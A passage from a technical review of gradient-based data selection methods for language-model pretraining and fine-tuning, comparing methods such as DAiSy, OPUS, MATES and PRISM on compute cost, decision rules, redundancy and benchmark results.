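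Sequence length is a more serious limit, because the double sum compares every token of the candidate with every token of the reference text. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) argues that the literature has therefore judged the direct method too harshly, and that which method needs less computation depends on the length of the sequences and the number of reference examples. For the 1,600-by-1,600 layer, the ghost formula needs fewer multiplications than the direct method only if the whole reference batch has fewer than about 800 tokens. Eight reference sequences of 512 tokens contain 4,096 tokens, about five times that threshold.

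Memory grows in the same way. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), a fine-tuning method, calls the table of token pairs prohibitive. For 32 candidate sequences and eight reference sequences of 512 tokens each, the table holds 67 million numbers per layer, or about 134 MB. At 6,144 tokens per sequence, it would take 19 GB per layer.

*Filter-then-Weight* avoids the table by combining the reference examples before it processes the candidates. Fan and Jaggi do much the same in DAiSy. They store the reference gradient of each layer as one matrix $V$, and compute the layer's contribution to the score of a document with $n$ tokens as

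$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \delta_t^{\top}\, V\, a_t$$

In the small example, $V a$ is $(4, 4)$, and its inner product with $\delta$ is again 16. The work now grows in proportion to document length, and the size of the reference set affects only the work needed to compute $V$. The software can also apply AdamW's preconditioner once to $V$ instead of to every candidate's gradient. The preconditioner multiplies each entry by a separate factor, so rescaling either gradient gives the same inner product.

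All of these formulas still require forward and backward passes over the candidates. Chen and colleagues measured GREATS at 92% of normal training speed in fine-tuning, but their normal run trains on all the candidates, so it already includes passes over the half that GREATS discards. Even against that baseline, GREATS took 88% of the steps but 96% of the time to reach the normal run's final accuracy.

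### Random projection and CountSketch

OPUS also has to compare candidates with each other, because it penalises a candidate that resembles those already in the batch. To make these comparisons, it compresses each gradient into a short list of numbers and stores the lists.

A random projection compresses a gradient by multiplying it by a fixed matrix of random numbers. Inner products between the compressed gradients equal those between the original gradients on average. But the largest weight matrix in GPT-2 XL has 10.24 million entries, and projecting its gradient to 8,192 numbers would need a random matrix with 84 billion entries.

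CountSketch is a much cheaper version. It assigns each entry of the gradient to one of $m$ buckets at random, flips its sign at random, and adds up the contents of each bucket. Every gradient gets the same assignment and the same signs. Write $\sigma_k$ for the sign (+1 or −1) given to entry $k$. The inner product of two sketches is then

$$g \cdot r \;+\; \sum_{\substack{k \neq l \\ \text{same bucket}}} \sigma_k \sigma_l\, g_k r_l$$

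The first term is the true inner product. The second comes from entries that share a bucket, and it averages to zero because the signs are random. Its typical size is the product of the two gradients' lengths divided by $\sqrt{m}$. With $m = 8{,}192$, the typical error in the cosine is about 0.011, so the sketch can easily reverse the order of two candidates whose cosines with the reference gradient are 0.010 and 0.005. OPUS sketches every layer separately, which should make the total error somewhat smaller.

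Wang and colleagues state that the compute needed for a sketch grows only with the sum of a layer's input and output dimensions under AdamW, but with their product under Muon. The AdamW estimate looks too low, because AdamW scales each weight separately. A rescaled outer product is therefore generally no longer an outer product, and computing the sketch then requires processing every entry of the matrix.

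The OPUS paper also tested three sketch sizes on GPT-2 Large. Average accuracy was 39.63% with 4,096 numbers, 40.25% with 8,192 and 39.34% with 16,384, against 39.72% for random selection. A larger sketch is more accurate, so there's no obvious reason for the largest to do worst. More likely, these averages vary by half a point or more between runs, about as much as OPUS gained over random selection in this setting.

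### Predicting scores with a small model

Even with perfect sketching, each document's gradient has to be computed before it can be compressed. The alternative is to score a limited number of documents with the language model and train a smaller model to predict the scores of the rest.

MATES, published by Yu, Das and Xiong in 2024, pauses training at intervals to measure how individual documents affect the reference loss. At each pause, for each of thousands of documents, it trains a copy of the model for one step on that document and measures the reference loss. This gives the actual effect of the step rather than a first-order estimate. BERT, a small language model, then learns to predict these effects from the text and scores the candidates for the next stretch of training. Fan and Jaggi ran MATES with 32,000 training steps between pauses, testing 80,000 documents this way at the first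 pause and 20,000 at each later one. At each pause, BERT scored five times as much text as the next stretch needed, and MATES kept a fifth of it.

When selection begins at step 2,500, as in DAiSy, the pauses account for 43 of the 77 GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) that Fan and Jaggi project for a full run. The comparison puts MATES at a disadvantage in one respect, because BERT was about as large as the 124-million-parameter model it selected data for. With a much larger model, running BERT would take a smaller share of the total.

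DAiSy has no pauses. Training already runs a backward pass on every document it uses, so the formula with $V$ can produce those documents' exact first-order scores at little extra cost. A linear model then learns to predict such scores from document embeddings:

1. Before training, a fixed embedding model, XLM-RoBERTa-base, turns each document in the corpus into 768 numbers.
2. The language model trains on randomly drawn documents for 2,500 steps, until its gradient scores become more stable.
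3. From then on, every 200 steps, the software runs the reference set through the model and stores the rescaled reference gradient $V$.
4. On every fourth step, it computes the score of each document in the training batch during the normal backward pass.
5. It replaces the scores with ranks, spread along a bell curve. In a batch of 200 documents, the best gets about 2.8, the middle ones get about 0 and the worst gets about −2.8.
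6. Every ten steps, it refits the linear model to these ranks by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Recent batches count for more than old ones.
7. For each new batch, it reads candidates until it has filled the window, takes the inner product of each embedding with the fitted coefficients, and trains on the documents with the highest predictions.

Using ranks in step 5 limits the effect of outliers. Without them, the most extreme document in a batch accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores, and a few outliers could have dominated the fit.

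The rate at which the linear model discounts old batches mattered when data was scarce. By default, the weight of a scored batch falls by 0.1% each time a new one arrives. When Fan and Jaggi limited the corpus to 10 billion tokens, small enough that a run with uniform sampling would repeat each document about three times, this slow decay led to repeated training on a narrow set of documents, and the language model overfitted. Of the settings they tried, a 10% fall per scored batch worked best.

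Two weaknesses follow from DAiSy's algorithm. Once selection starts, the linear model is trained only on documents it has selected, so it gets little evidence about the kinds of text it rejects. The model's only input is the document's embedding, so its scores miss some of the detail that makes gradients attractive. Two copies of an article that differ only in the year of a battle will have almost the same embedding, and so almost the same predicted score, even if their gradients differ.

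### What the cheap scores achieve

Fan and Jaggi tested DAiSy on models trained from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb. The toughest baseline is embedding similarity, which uses the same embeddings as DAiSy. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks, with benchmark questions as the reference set. Uniform sampling scored 43.22% with the smaller model and 49.01% with the larger.

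| Candidate window | Similarity, 124 million parameters | DAiSy, 124 million | Similarity, 720 million | DAiSy, 720 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45.11 | 45.15 | 51.63 | 52.40 |
| 16 | 45.61 | 46.93 | 52.44 | 53.77 |
| 64 | 46.38 | 48.52 | 51.84 | 54.11 |

For the smaller model at a window of 4, the gradients added nothing beyond what the embeddings provided. Their contribution grew as selection became stricter, reaching about two points at a window of 64. MATES, with a window of 5, averaged 43.61% on the smaller model, barely above uniform sampling.

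At a window of 4, DAiSy reached uniform sampling's final loss on held-out benchmark questions with 7.6 times fewer tokens for the smaller model and 4.7 times fewer for the larger. These ratios overstate the method's benefit because they measure progress on the kind of text that the reference set rewards, and the same runs got worse at predicting ordinary web text.

Fan and Jaggi also tested whether the pretraining gain would survive fine-tuning. They trained the 720-million-parameter models for up to five epochs on Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers, and evaluated them on seven reasoning benchmarks. These models had used highly rated FineWeb-Edu pages as the reference set. With plain prompts and a window of 16, DAiSy scored 5.0 points higher than uniform sampling before tuning and 3.9 points higher after five epochs. With prompts in the tuning data's chat format, its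 lead after five epochs was 3.7 points. For a window of 64, the final leads were 2.4 points with plain prompts and 3.2 with chat prompts.

So most of the advantage survived, at least at this size. It didn't extend to following instructions, where all the models improved about equally. The best scores on IFEval, which tests this, were 35.9% for uniform sampling and 36.8% to 37.3% for DAiSy. Embedding similarity also beat DAiSy in one comparison, with a window of 4 and plain prompts. Its best average over the five epochs was 51.6%, against 49.6% for DAiSy and 49.0% for uniform sampling.

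### GPU-hours

Fan and Jaggi also timed each method. The table gives their results for the 124-million-parameter model on the full 33.6 billion tokens.

| Method | Candidate window | Time relative to uniform sampling | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | – | 1.00 | 28.8 |
| Embedding similarity | 4 | 1.14 | 32.8 |
| Embedding similarity | 64 | 1.51 | 43.5 |
| DAiSy | 2 | 1.13 | 32.6 |
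| DAiSy | 4 | 1.17 | 33.7 |
| DAiSy | 16 | 1.19 | 34.4 |
| DAiSy | 64 | 1.51 | 43.4 |
| MATES | 5 | 2.67 | 76.8 (projected) |
| OPUS, choosing fixed-length sequences | 2 | 4.35 | 125 (projected) |
| OPUS, choosing documents | 2 | 7.27 | 209 (projected) |

The results at equal compute matter more than the projections. After about 28.8 GPU-hours, the loss on benchmark questions was 3.519 for uniform sampling, 3.573 for MATES and 3.625 for OPUS, which had completed only about 39,000 of 256,000 steps. Both methods were worse than not selecting data. MATES lowers the loss more per token, reaching 3.435 after the full 33.6 billion tokens, but it takes more than twice as long to process them.

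DAiSy slows training more than its added arithmetic would suggest. Fan and Jaggi count only 5.6% more arithmetic operations. Scoring a batch adds 19.9% to a training step, or 5.0% when spread over four steps, and refreshing the reference gradient adds the other 0.6%. But training was 17% slower with a window of 4 and 51% slower with a window of 64.

They attribute about three percentage points to reading the candidates' embeddings from storage, which leaves about half of the 17% unexplained. The rows for embedding similarity help explain the rest. That method computes no gradient scores, but it was already 14% slower than uniform sampling at a window of 4, and at 64 it took as long as DAiSy. Nearly all the extra time must therefore come from work the two methods share, such as reading embeddings, ranking candidates and packing the chosen documents into batches. Most of this work is not GPU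 arithmetic, but the GPU-hours include the time the GPU spends waiting for it.

These delays matter less when each step takes longer. For a model with 720 million parameters, uniform sampling took 116.6 GPU-hours, while DAiSy took 123.5 (6% more) with a window of 4 and 130.8 (12% more) with a window of 64.

### The cost of the embeddings

The GPU-hours in the table are the time per step multiplied by the number of steps and the number of GPUs. They therefore leave out the work of embedding the corpus beforehand, which could be the largest share of the total compute.

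The size of the embedding model gives a rough estimate of the compute needed for embedding. XLM-RoBERTa-base has about 85 million parameters in its transformer layers, so a forward pass takes about 170 million operations per token. Training the 124-million-parameter model takes 855 million per token, so embedding a token takes about a fifth as much compute as training on it. A window of 4 needs four embedded tokens for each one trained on, which adds about 80% to the compute of a single run. At a window of 64, embedding would take around 13 times as much compute as training. For the 720-million-parameter model, the same estimate gives about 15% of the training compute at a window of 4 and 2.4 times the training compute at a window of 64. The true figures would be lower if the embedding model read only the beginning of long documents.

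Fan and Jaggi used one set of embeddings for many runs. A laboratory that trains many models on one corpus can also spread the compute for embedding across them. Even for a single run, DAiSy with a window of 4 could use less compute than uniform sampling. If it needs 7.6 times fewer tokens to match uniform sampling, training plus embedding would take roughly a quarter of the compute, and the figure for the larger model is about the same. But these estimates are again for matching loss on benchmark questions. For a single small model with a window of 64, the embeddings alone would take far more compute than the whole uniform run.

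### The disagreement over OPUS

Wang and colleagues report a 4.7% overhead for OPUS, while Fan and Jaggi's table lists it as 335% or 627%. The two teams must have measured different workloads, and several differences are visible.

One is how much text OPUS scored. It scores at most 512 tokens of each candidate in both cases, but the GPT-2 XL sequences were 6,144 tokens long and Fan and Jaggi's were 2,048. OPUS scores two candidates for each sequence used in training, so it scores a sixth as many tokens as the model trains on in the first case and half as many in the second. The share is higher still when OPUS chooses whole documents, because many are short enough to score in full.

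Model size is another factor. A training step in Fan and Jaggi's smaller model takes a tenth of a second, so any fixed overhead looks large by comparison. Sketching also takes almost the same time for each candidate, regardless of length. Short documents mean more candidates for the same amount of training text, which would help explain why choosing documents was slower than choosing sequences.

But these differences don't account for either figure. For GPT-2 XL, forward and backward passes on a sixth as many tokens should add about 17%, or about 13% after allowing for the extra compute that attention needs in long sequences. The reported 4.7% is closer to what the forward passes alone would add, which fits Wang and colleagues' description of the overhead as "additional forward computation", but their scores also require a backward pass. In Fan and Jaggi's runs on fixed-length sequences,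 the passes should add about 50%, and the measured increase was nearly seven times that. Most of the increase must come from sketching and inefficient code.

*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026), from a third team, describes using OPUS to train a 5-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The training steps alone ran at 36,737 tokens per second and the whole system at 30,429, so each token took 21% longer. About one percentage point of that is probably ordinary overhead such as saving the model, judging by a similar run without OPUS. To keep the slowdown this small, Shravan wrote custom GPU code and chose the data for ten training steps in each scoring pass, so some scores were ten steps out of date. This was difficult partly because the model's parameters were split across GPUs, as is common for large models, and the software had to switch between training and scoring. The original OPUS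 runs kept a full copy of the model on each GPU.

The 4.7% figure is incomplete in a similar way to DAiSy's figures. According to Shravan, it covers the reference gradient, the scoring, the sketches and the sampling, but this list does not include building Bench-Proxy, for which OPUS embeds the documents of the pretraining corpus.

Fan and Jaggi ran the comparison, which included their own method, so they had less reason to optimise OPUS than its inventors did. The result depends heavily on how well OPUS is optimised. With an overhead of 4.7%, it would have completed about 245,000 steps in 28.8 GPU-hours instead of 39,000. Their measurements are good evidence that OPUS is hard to run efficiently on small models and short documents, but weak evidence about what a well-engineered version would achieve.

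OPUS is worth its overhead only if it replaces enough training. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it beat random selection that used twice as many tokens in three of four settings, though by only 0.12 points in one of them. On those results, it would still be worth using at Shravan's figure of 21% overhead. At 335% overhead, it would have to match random selection with more than four times as much training. Wang and colleagues report savings that large, including an eightfold reduction in computation for GPT-2 XL on FineWeb and the sixfold gain in continued pretraining. But in the GPT-2 XL runs with AdamW, random selection with twice as many tokens did slightly better than OPUS, so a developer could not count on saving that much.

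## Turning scores into weights, filters and batches

The training software needs a rule for turning the candidates' scores into a batch. In its GPT-2 runs, OPUS scores 32 sequences at a time and trains on 16. Which 16 are best, and whether to weight them equally, depends on how accurate the scores are and how similar the candidates are to one another.

### Four decision rules

Suppose five pages have alignment scores of 2, 1, 0.1, −0.1 and −2. Ren and colleagues clip negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, which gives weights of about 0.65, 0.32, 0.03, 0 and 0. A fixed threshold keeps every page above a set score and weights them equally. Top-k selection keeps the k highest-scoring pages, however low their scores are. Boltzmann sampling, also called softmax sampling, draws pages at random, with probability proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$ for a page with score $s$, where the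 constant $\tau$ is the temperature.

The last two columns of the table show the chance that a page is one of two drawn by Boltzmann sampling without replacement.

| Score | Clipped weight | Threshold of 0 | Top 2 | Boltzmann, τ = 0.25 | Boltzmann, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | keep | keep | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.32 | keep | keep | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | keep | drop | 0.03 | 0.26 |
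| −0.1 | 0 | drop | drop | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| −2 | 0 | drop | drop | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The rules differ most on the two pages near zero. Scores from a small reference batch could easily be off by more than the 0.2 that separates these pages. With a threshold, one of them counts as much as the best page and the other is dropped. With clipped weights, the same error matters little, because a page that barely scores above zero gets almost no weight. Top-k selection drops both pages here, but with k = 4 it would keep both, including the one that probably does slight harm. Top-k also always fills the batch, even when no candidate is any good, while a threshold can leave it half empty.

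Boltzmann sampling gives the two pages similar chances, which seems right when nobody can tell them apart. But at a temperature of 1, it also selects the clearly harmful page in 3% of draws. Higher temperatures bring every page's chance closer to 40%, the chance under uniform sampling.

Doubling every score doesn't change clipped weights or top-k selection, which is a practical advantage. In Boltzmann sampling, it has the same effect as halving the temperature. Fan and Jaggi found that the scale of raw gradient scores drifts during training, so a fixed temperature could produce nearly uniform sampling at one stage and nearly top-k selection at another. OPUS scores also contain the learning rate as a factor, so selection becomes more random as the learning rate falls unless the temperature falls too.

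Wang and colleagues chose Boltzmann sampling for OPUS because top-k selection relies on an exact reference gradient, and they compute theirs from only eight sequences. On GPT-2 XL with Muon, sampling scored 1.3 points higher than taking the top-scoring candidates, but the pronoun test WSC could account for most of that difference. For the continued pretraining of Qwen3-8B, they took the top half of the candidates, so random sampling did not contribute to that result.

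*Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* (2026) argues that hard filtering often reduces the diversity of the data, and that models generalise better when every example is kept and only the weights are adjusted during training. But weighting saves no training compute, since the model still processes every example.

### Why scores don't add up

All four rules treat each page separately. Under the one-step approximation, the value of a batch is the sum of its members' scores, so two copies of a good page look twice as valuable as one. In practice, the first copy moves the model in the useful direction, so the second adds less.

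Adding curvature to the approximation captures this. Write $u_i$ for the update direction of example $i$, which is its raw gradient under plain gradient descent and its rescaled gradient under AdamW. Let $G$ be the sum of these directions over the examples already chosen, and $H$ the Hessian of the reference loss. A step of $-\alpha G$ lowers the reference loss by about

$$F(G) = \alpha\, g_{\text{ref}} \cdot G - \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, G \cdot H G$$

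Adding a candidate $z$ changes $G$ to $G + u_z$. The extra fall in the loss is

$$F(G + u_z) - F(G) = \alpha\, g_{\text{ref}} \cdot u_z \;-\; \alpha^2\, u_z \cdot H G \;-\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, u_z \cdot H u_z$$

The first term is the candidate's ordinary score. The second is the redundancy penalty, which is large when the candidate pushes the model in the same directions as the examples already chosen and the loss curves steeply in those directions. The third accounts for the candidate's own step overshooting. The OPUS score is this expression without the third term and with $H$ replaced by the identity matrix, a simplification taken from *GREATS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

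Both methods build the batch one example at a time, adding each choice to $G$ and then rescoring the remaining candidates. GREATS always picks the candidate with the highest score, while OPUS picks the next one by Boltzmann sampling.

Suppose the reference gradient is $(2, 2)$, the learning rate is 1 and the loss really does have a curvature of 1 in every direction. Page A has the update direction $(1, 0)$ and scores 2. So does an exact copy of A. Page B has the direction $(0, 0.75)$ and scores 1.5. Ranking by individual scores would select A and its copy. Once A is in the batch, the scores change:

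| Candidate | Individual score | Redundancy penalty | Adjusted score | True further fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.22 |

The adjusted rule correctly picks B. Its scores are still too high, because it leaves out the overshoot term.

At realistic learning rates, the penalty in this form may be too weak to matter. Dividing the rule by $\alpha$ gives $u_z \cdot (g_{\text{ref}} - \alpha G)$. With raw gradients and a learning rate of 0.002, 15 copies of a page whose gradient equals the reference gradient would lower the score of a sixteenth copy by only 3%. The true curvature in steep directions may be far greater than 1, but the identity matrix sets it to 1 in every direction. In OPUS the penalty may be stronger, because AdamW enlarges the update wherever recent gradients have been small.

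Choosing one example at a time can also miss the best batch. This greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value if each example adds less value the more the batch already contains. *PRISM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample showing that estimates like those in GREATS do not always satisfy this condition. It can fail because $u_z \cdot G$ is negative when a candidate's update opposes those already chosen, which turns the penalty into a bonus.

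### Measuring group effects in pretraining

*Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling* (Yu, Peng et al., 2025) measured how much these interactions matter by comparing documents chosen for their individual effects with documents chosen for their effect as a group. The two selections diverged after about a hundred documents, fewer than a modern pretraining batch contains. Selecting for the group effect nearly doubled the potential gain.

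Their method, Group-MATES, extends MATES from single documents to pairs. It trains a copy of the language model on one document and then another, and records how far the reference loss falls. A small model learns to predict this joint effect as

$$I_1 - a\left(\frac{\text{sim}}{b} - 1\right) I_2$$

where $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the predicted individual effects, sim is the cosine between the two documents' embeddings, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that both start at 1 and change with training. At the starting values, a second document identical to the first adds nothing, an unrelated one adds its full effect, and one with an opposite embedding adds twice its effect. To make large-scale selection affordable, Yu and colleagues group similar documents into clusters and consider interactions only within each cluster.

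The Group-MATES experiments use DCLM, a benchmark for pretraining data whose corpus has already been extensively cleaned, deduplicated and filtered by a quality model. Random selection is therefore a strong baseline. The table gives the average score over 22 tasks.

| Selection method | 412 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.214 | 0.295 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 0.218 | 0.293 |
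| MATES | 0.223 | 0.303 |
| Group-MATES | 0.235 | 0.307 |

The headline gain of 10% over random selection applies only to the smaller model. The larger model gained 4%, and MATES already provided most of that. About three quarters of the smaller model's improvement over MATES comes from five symbolic problem-solving tasks, so the evidence that modelling groups helps broadly is weak. Selection added about 14% to the smaller model's training compute and 7% to the larger model's.

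### Repetition in a limited pool

When good text is scarce, redundancy across a run matters more than redundancy within a batch. In Fan and Jaggi's runs, which drew 33.6 billion tokens from a pool of 10 billion, DAiSy overfitted at its default setting, but the repetition in uniform sampling did no visible harm compared with sampling from all of FineWeb.

Selection repeats text much more unevenly. With a candidate window of 16, the software reads through the pool about 54 times during the run and keeps a sixteenth of what it reads. If the ranking never changed, the model would train on roughly the same 0.6 billion tokens 54 times.

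DAiSy's ranking changes only as fast as its linear model discounts old scores. Each time a new batch is scored, the model multiplies the weight of every earlier batch by a memory factor, $\gamma$. With the default of 0.999, it averages over roughly the last 1,000 scored batches, compared with roughly 100 at 0.99 and ten at 0.9. At 0, it uses only the latest batch.

With $\gamma$ at 0.999 or 0.99, the language model had overfitted by about 20 billion tokens, then partly recovered as the selector moved on to unseen text. With embedding similarity, whose ranking never changes, overfitting lasted until the end of training. Values of 0.1 and 0 avoided overfitting and beat uniform sampling, but their short memory made the score predictions less accurate than at 0.9, the best setting. Even at 0.9, selection helped much less than it had with an unlimited corpus.

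Fan and Jaggi also tried four penalties for redundancy:

- The count penalty lowers a document's score each time the model trains on it. It raised the share of the pool used at least once to 80%, without improving the loss on benchmark questions.
- The embedding penalty lowers the score of a document that resembles those already in the batch. Coverage rose to 60%, again without helping on the benchmarks.
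- The gradient penalty lowers the score of a document whose gradient agrees with those of the others in the batch. Coverage rose by only about ten percentage points, but the losses on benchmark questions and on ordinary web text both improved.
- The momentum penalty lowers the score of a document whose gradient agrees with AdamW's running average of recent gradients. It gave the lowest losses of the four and needed almost no extra work, because the optimiser already stores that average.

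Showing the model more documents was therefore not enough. The useful penalties favoured documents that would change the model in ways recent training had not. Each setting was run only once, so the ranking of the last two penalties is uncertain.

### Filtering first, then weighting

*Filter-then-Weight* (April 2026) combines a redundancy rule with adjustable weights. It looks for a small set of examples whose weighted gradients add up to the reference gradient, after allowing for the optimiser:

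1. Start with the reference gradient as the residual, the part still to be matched.
2. Pick the candidate whose gradient has the largest inner product with the residual.
3. Subtract that candidate's gradient from the residual, and repeat until the batch is full.
4. Fix the chosen examples and find the weights, none of them negative, that bring their combined gradient closest to the reference gradient.

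The filtering steps use almost the same rule as GREATS, but with 1 in place of the learning rate in the penalty, which makes the penalty much stronger. In the example with pages A and B, the residual falls from $(2, 2)$ to $(1, 2)$ after A is chosen, and B is chosen next, as before. The last step would then give A a weight of 2 and B a weight of about 2.67, which reproduces the reference gradient exactly.

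An older method, GRAD-MATCH, recalculates all the weights each time it adds an example. According to *Filter-then-Weight*, this makes selection unstable on language models because the weights fit the noise in the gradients. With negative weights allowed, training diverged within a few hundred steps.

The experiments fine-tuned two small models on 5% of about 270,000 instructions and answers. The table shows Llama-3.2-1B's scores on TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, at the best and last checkpoints of each run. Scores are out of 100 and measure overlap with the correct answers.

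| Method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 42.5 | 38.7 |
| GRAD-MATCH | 45.4 | 44.2 |
| Top-k selection, then weighting | 48.7 | 45.1 |
| LESS | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| GREATS | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| Filter-then-Weight | 48.9 | 48.7 |

Accounting for redundancy seems to matter most late in training, since top-k selection with the same weighting step reached nearly the same peak and then declined. Filter-then-Weight leads GREATS by 1.5 points at the last checkpoint, but its standard deviation across runs is 2.7.

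The benefit of weighting alone is less clear. The paper estimates it by comparing the full method with a version that only filters, but that version's scores are identical to those of LESS, which ranks examples individually. If both sets of scores come from the same runs, the comparison changes the filter as well as the weights. With raw instead of rescaled gradients, adding weights lowered the score and made it much more variable.

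### Selection without a reference set

PRISM, published by Tang and colleagues in November 2026, takes its target gradient from the batch itself. It selects 8 of 16 candidates and weights them so that their combined gradient stays close to the average gradient of all 16.

PRISM first computes the inner product of every pair of candidate gradients from layer inputs and error signals, with a rescaling that approximates AdamW's. It then projects each candidate's gradient onto each possible representative's, counting negative projections as zero. The greedy procedure picks the representatives that account for the most squared gradient length. Each representative's weight is the total length of the projections assigned to it, divided by the length of its own gradient. A candidate whose gradient opposes those of all the representatives adds nothing to the update.

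Tang and colleagues compared PRISM with training on all 16 candidates and with methods that used a reference set of five examples. The table gives scores after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks (BBH), multilingual questions (TyDiQA) and school arithmetic (GSM8K), each with a different model of seven or eight billion parameters.

| Method | BBH | TyDiQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 candidates | 54.2 | 51.8 | 74.6 |
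| Random 8 | 51.8 | 48.9 | 71.9 |
| GREATS | 56.4 | 65.4 | 76.8 |
| OPUS | 56.9 | 58.4 | 77.1 |
| PRISM | 57.6 | 63.1 | 77.9 |

Five reference examples make a very noisy target, so the comparison may understate how well GREATS and OPUS can perform. PRISM was also slower per step than training on every candidate (1.92 seconds versus 1.28 on Llama-3.1-8B).

Tang and colleagues then corrupted 20% of the training answers. Only 4.1% of PRISM's selections were corrupted, compared with 8.9% for GREATS and 10.4% for OPUS. An older method that matches gradients by distance selected 24.8%, more than random choice would. Chen and colleagues, whose method also compares examples within the batch, similarly found that corrupted answers made up 3.6% of its selections, compared with 9.8% for GREATS and 27.5% for GRAD-MATCH. With 40% of answers corrupted, their method scored 53.3% on average, compared with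 47.4% for training on everything.

PRISM's formula only partly explains its success. An outlier is guaranteed to have no influence only if PRISM does not pick it as a representative. Because the procedure rewards squared length, a lone gradient ten times longer than the others contributes as much as a hundred ordinary ones, so PRISM should pick it first. Tang and colleagues report that PRISM rarely picked outliers in practice, which suggests that few rescaled gradients were that extreme.

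Using the batch as its own reference also assumes that most of the batch is worth learning. Web spam often comes from templates, so several spam pages in one batch could have similar gradients, which would make the method more likely to select them. Tang and colleagues warn that the method can also under-weight legitimate but rare text, such as minority dialects. When they fine-tuned a base model on an unfamiliar chat format, PRISM scored 0.148 on a summarisation test after 300 steps, against 0.214 for training on everything. After 1,000 steps PRISM led by 0.376 to 0.341, so selection may do harm while a model is still learning the basics.

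That result matters for pretraining, which starts from an untrained model. Filter-then-Weight and PRISM were tested only on fine-tuning, in experiments that updated small add-on matrices instead of all the parameters. Their gains have not been shown to carry over to training from scratch.

### Good and bad tokens in one document

A page can contain a useful article followed by an advertisement. If the article contributes 3 to the score and the advertisement −2, the page scores 1 and a document filter keeps both. Removing only the advertisement would raise the score to 3. OPUS may also miss the end of a long page, because it scores at most 512 tokens.

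Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Token-Level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-Tuning Datasets*, filter individual tokens instead. Their method, XTF, does not compare gradients with a reference set. It marks a token in a training answer as noise if it fails any one of three tests:

- The model pays very little attention to the token, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that it matters little for reasoning.
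- The model already assigns the token a probability above 95%, so there is little left to learn from it.
- The token's embedding is far from the average embedding of the task's data, which suggests that it is irrelevant.

The text stays intact, so the model still reads the marked tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Across seven models, accuracy improved by up to 13.3% in mathematics and 13.7% in medicine compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The largest gain in code generation was 6.3%. Like the results for Filter-then-Weight and PRISM, these come from fine-tuning.

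XTF would be poor at finding factual errors. If a fluent page gives the wrong year for a battle, that year probably has a high loss, so the second test would keep it. That test mostly removes tokens whose gradients are already small. If the software averages the loss over the remaining tokens, the test's main effect is to give those tokens more weight.

Gradient scores are hard to define for single tokens. DAiSy's formula scores a document by summing over token positions, so it could also give a separate score for each position. But later tokens draw on earlier ones through attention, so each position's score includes errors at later positions. *Filter-then-Weight* tried a simpler version that compared gradients only at matching positions in the candidate and reference texts, and performance collapsed. Yang and colleagues note that earlier work on selecting tokens during pretraining relied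 on changes in loss, guided by a high-quality dataset. They object that nobody had shown such datasets to be free of noisy tokens.

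## What the scores respond to: length, format, content and rarity

A training example can get a high alignment score because it teaches the model something the reference set tests. It can also score high because its gradient has a large norm or its answer has the same layout as the reference answers.

### Short texts and long gradients

The inner product favours large gradients, and short texts tend to have them. An example's loss is an average over its tokens, so its gradient is the average of the tokens' gradients. The tokens' gradients point in different directions and partly cancel, and they cancel more in longer texts. If they were unrelated, the average over 100 tokens would be a fifth as large as the average over four.

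In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the pattern in fine-tuning data. They computed the gradients of 10,000 Dolly examples on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that already follows instructions, and sorted the examples into three groups by gradient length.

| Group | Mean gradient length | Mean loss | Mean answer length (tokens) |
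|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.35 | 1.67 | 201.7 |
| Moderate | 3.89 | 2.33 | 54.6 |
| High | 16.77 | 5.23 | 11.5 |

Classification tasks made up 28.6% of the high group, about twice their share of Dolly. Bach and colleagues attribute the long gradients to a format mismatch, in which the model has learned to write at length and so gives one-word answers a low probability. Averaging probably also contributes. Shortening an answer from 54.6 tokens to 11.5 would make an average of unrelated token gradients about 2.2 times longer, but the measured ratio was 4.3. The higher loss could account for the rest.

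### What the cosine discards

The cosine removes the direct effect of gradient size, but that size also determines how far a training step moves the model. If the reference gradient is $(2, 1)$, a useful page with gradient $(1, 1)$ has an inner product of 3 and a cosine of 0.95. A cookie notice that the model already predicts almost perfectly might have the gradient $(0.01, 0.005)$, with an inner product of 0.025 and a cosine of 1. Ranking by cosine would put the notice first, although a step on it would lower the reference loss by less than a hundredth as much as a step on the useful page.

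Long gradients can also mark examples that make a model less safe. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on the 3,000 Dolly examples with the longest gradients, then tested it with harmful requests. It gave unsafe answers to 18.4% of them, compared with 5.8% after fine-tuning on 3,000 examples with mid-length gradients and 2.1% before any fine-tuning. None of the training examples was designed to be harmful. A cosine score would ignore this difference in length.

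The cosine also does not completely remove the advantage of short texts. Suppose every token's gradient has length 1, all of these gradients are at right angles to each other, and only one token's gradient in each text is aligned with a reference gradient of length 1.

| Text | Inner product, loss summed over tokens | Inner product, loss averaged | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
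| 100 tokens | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

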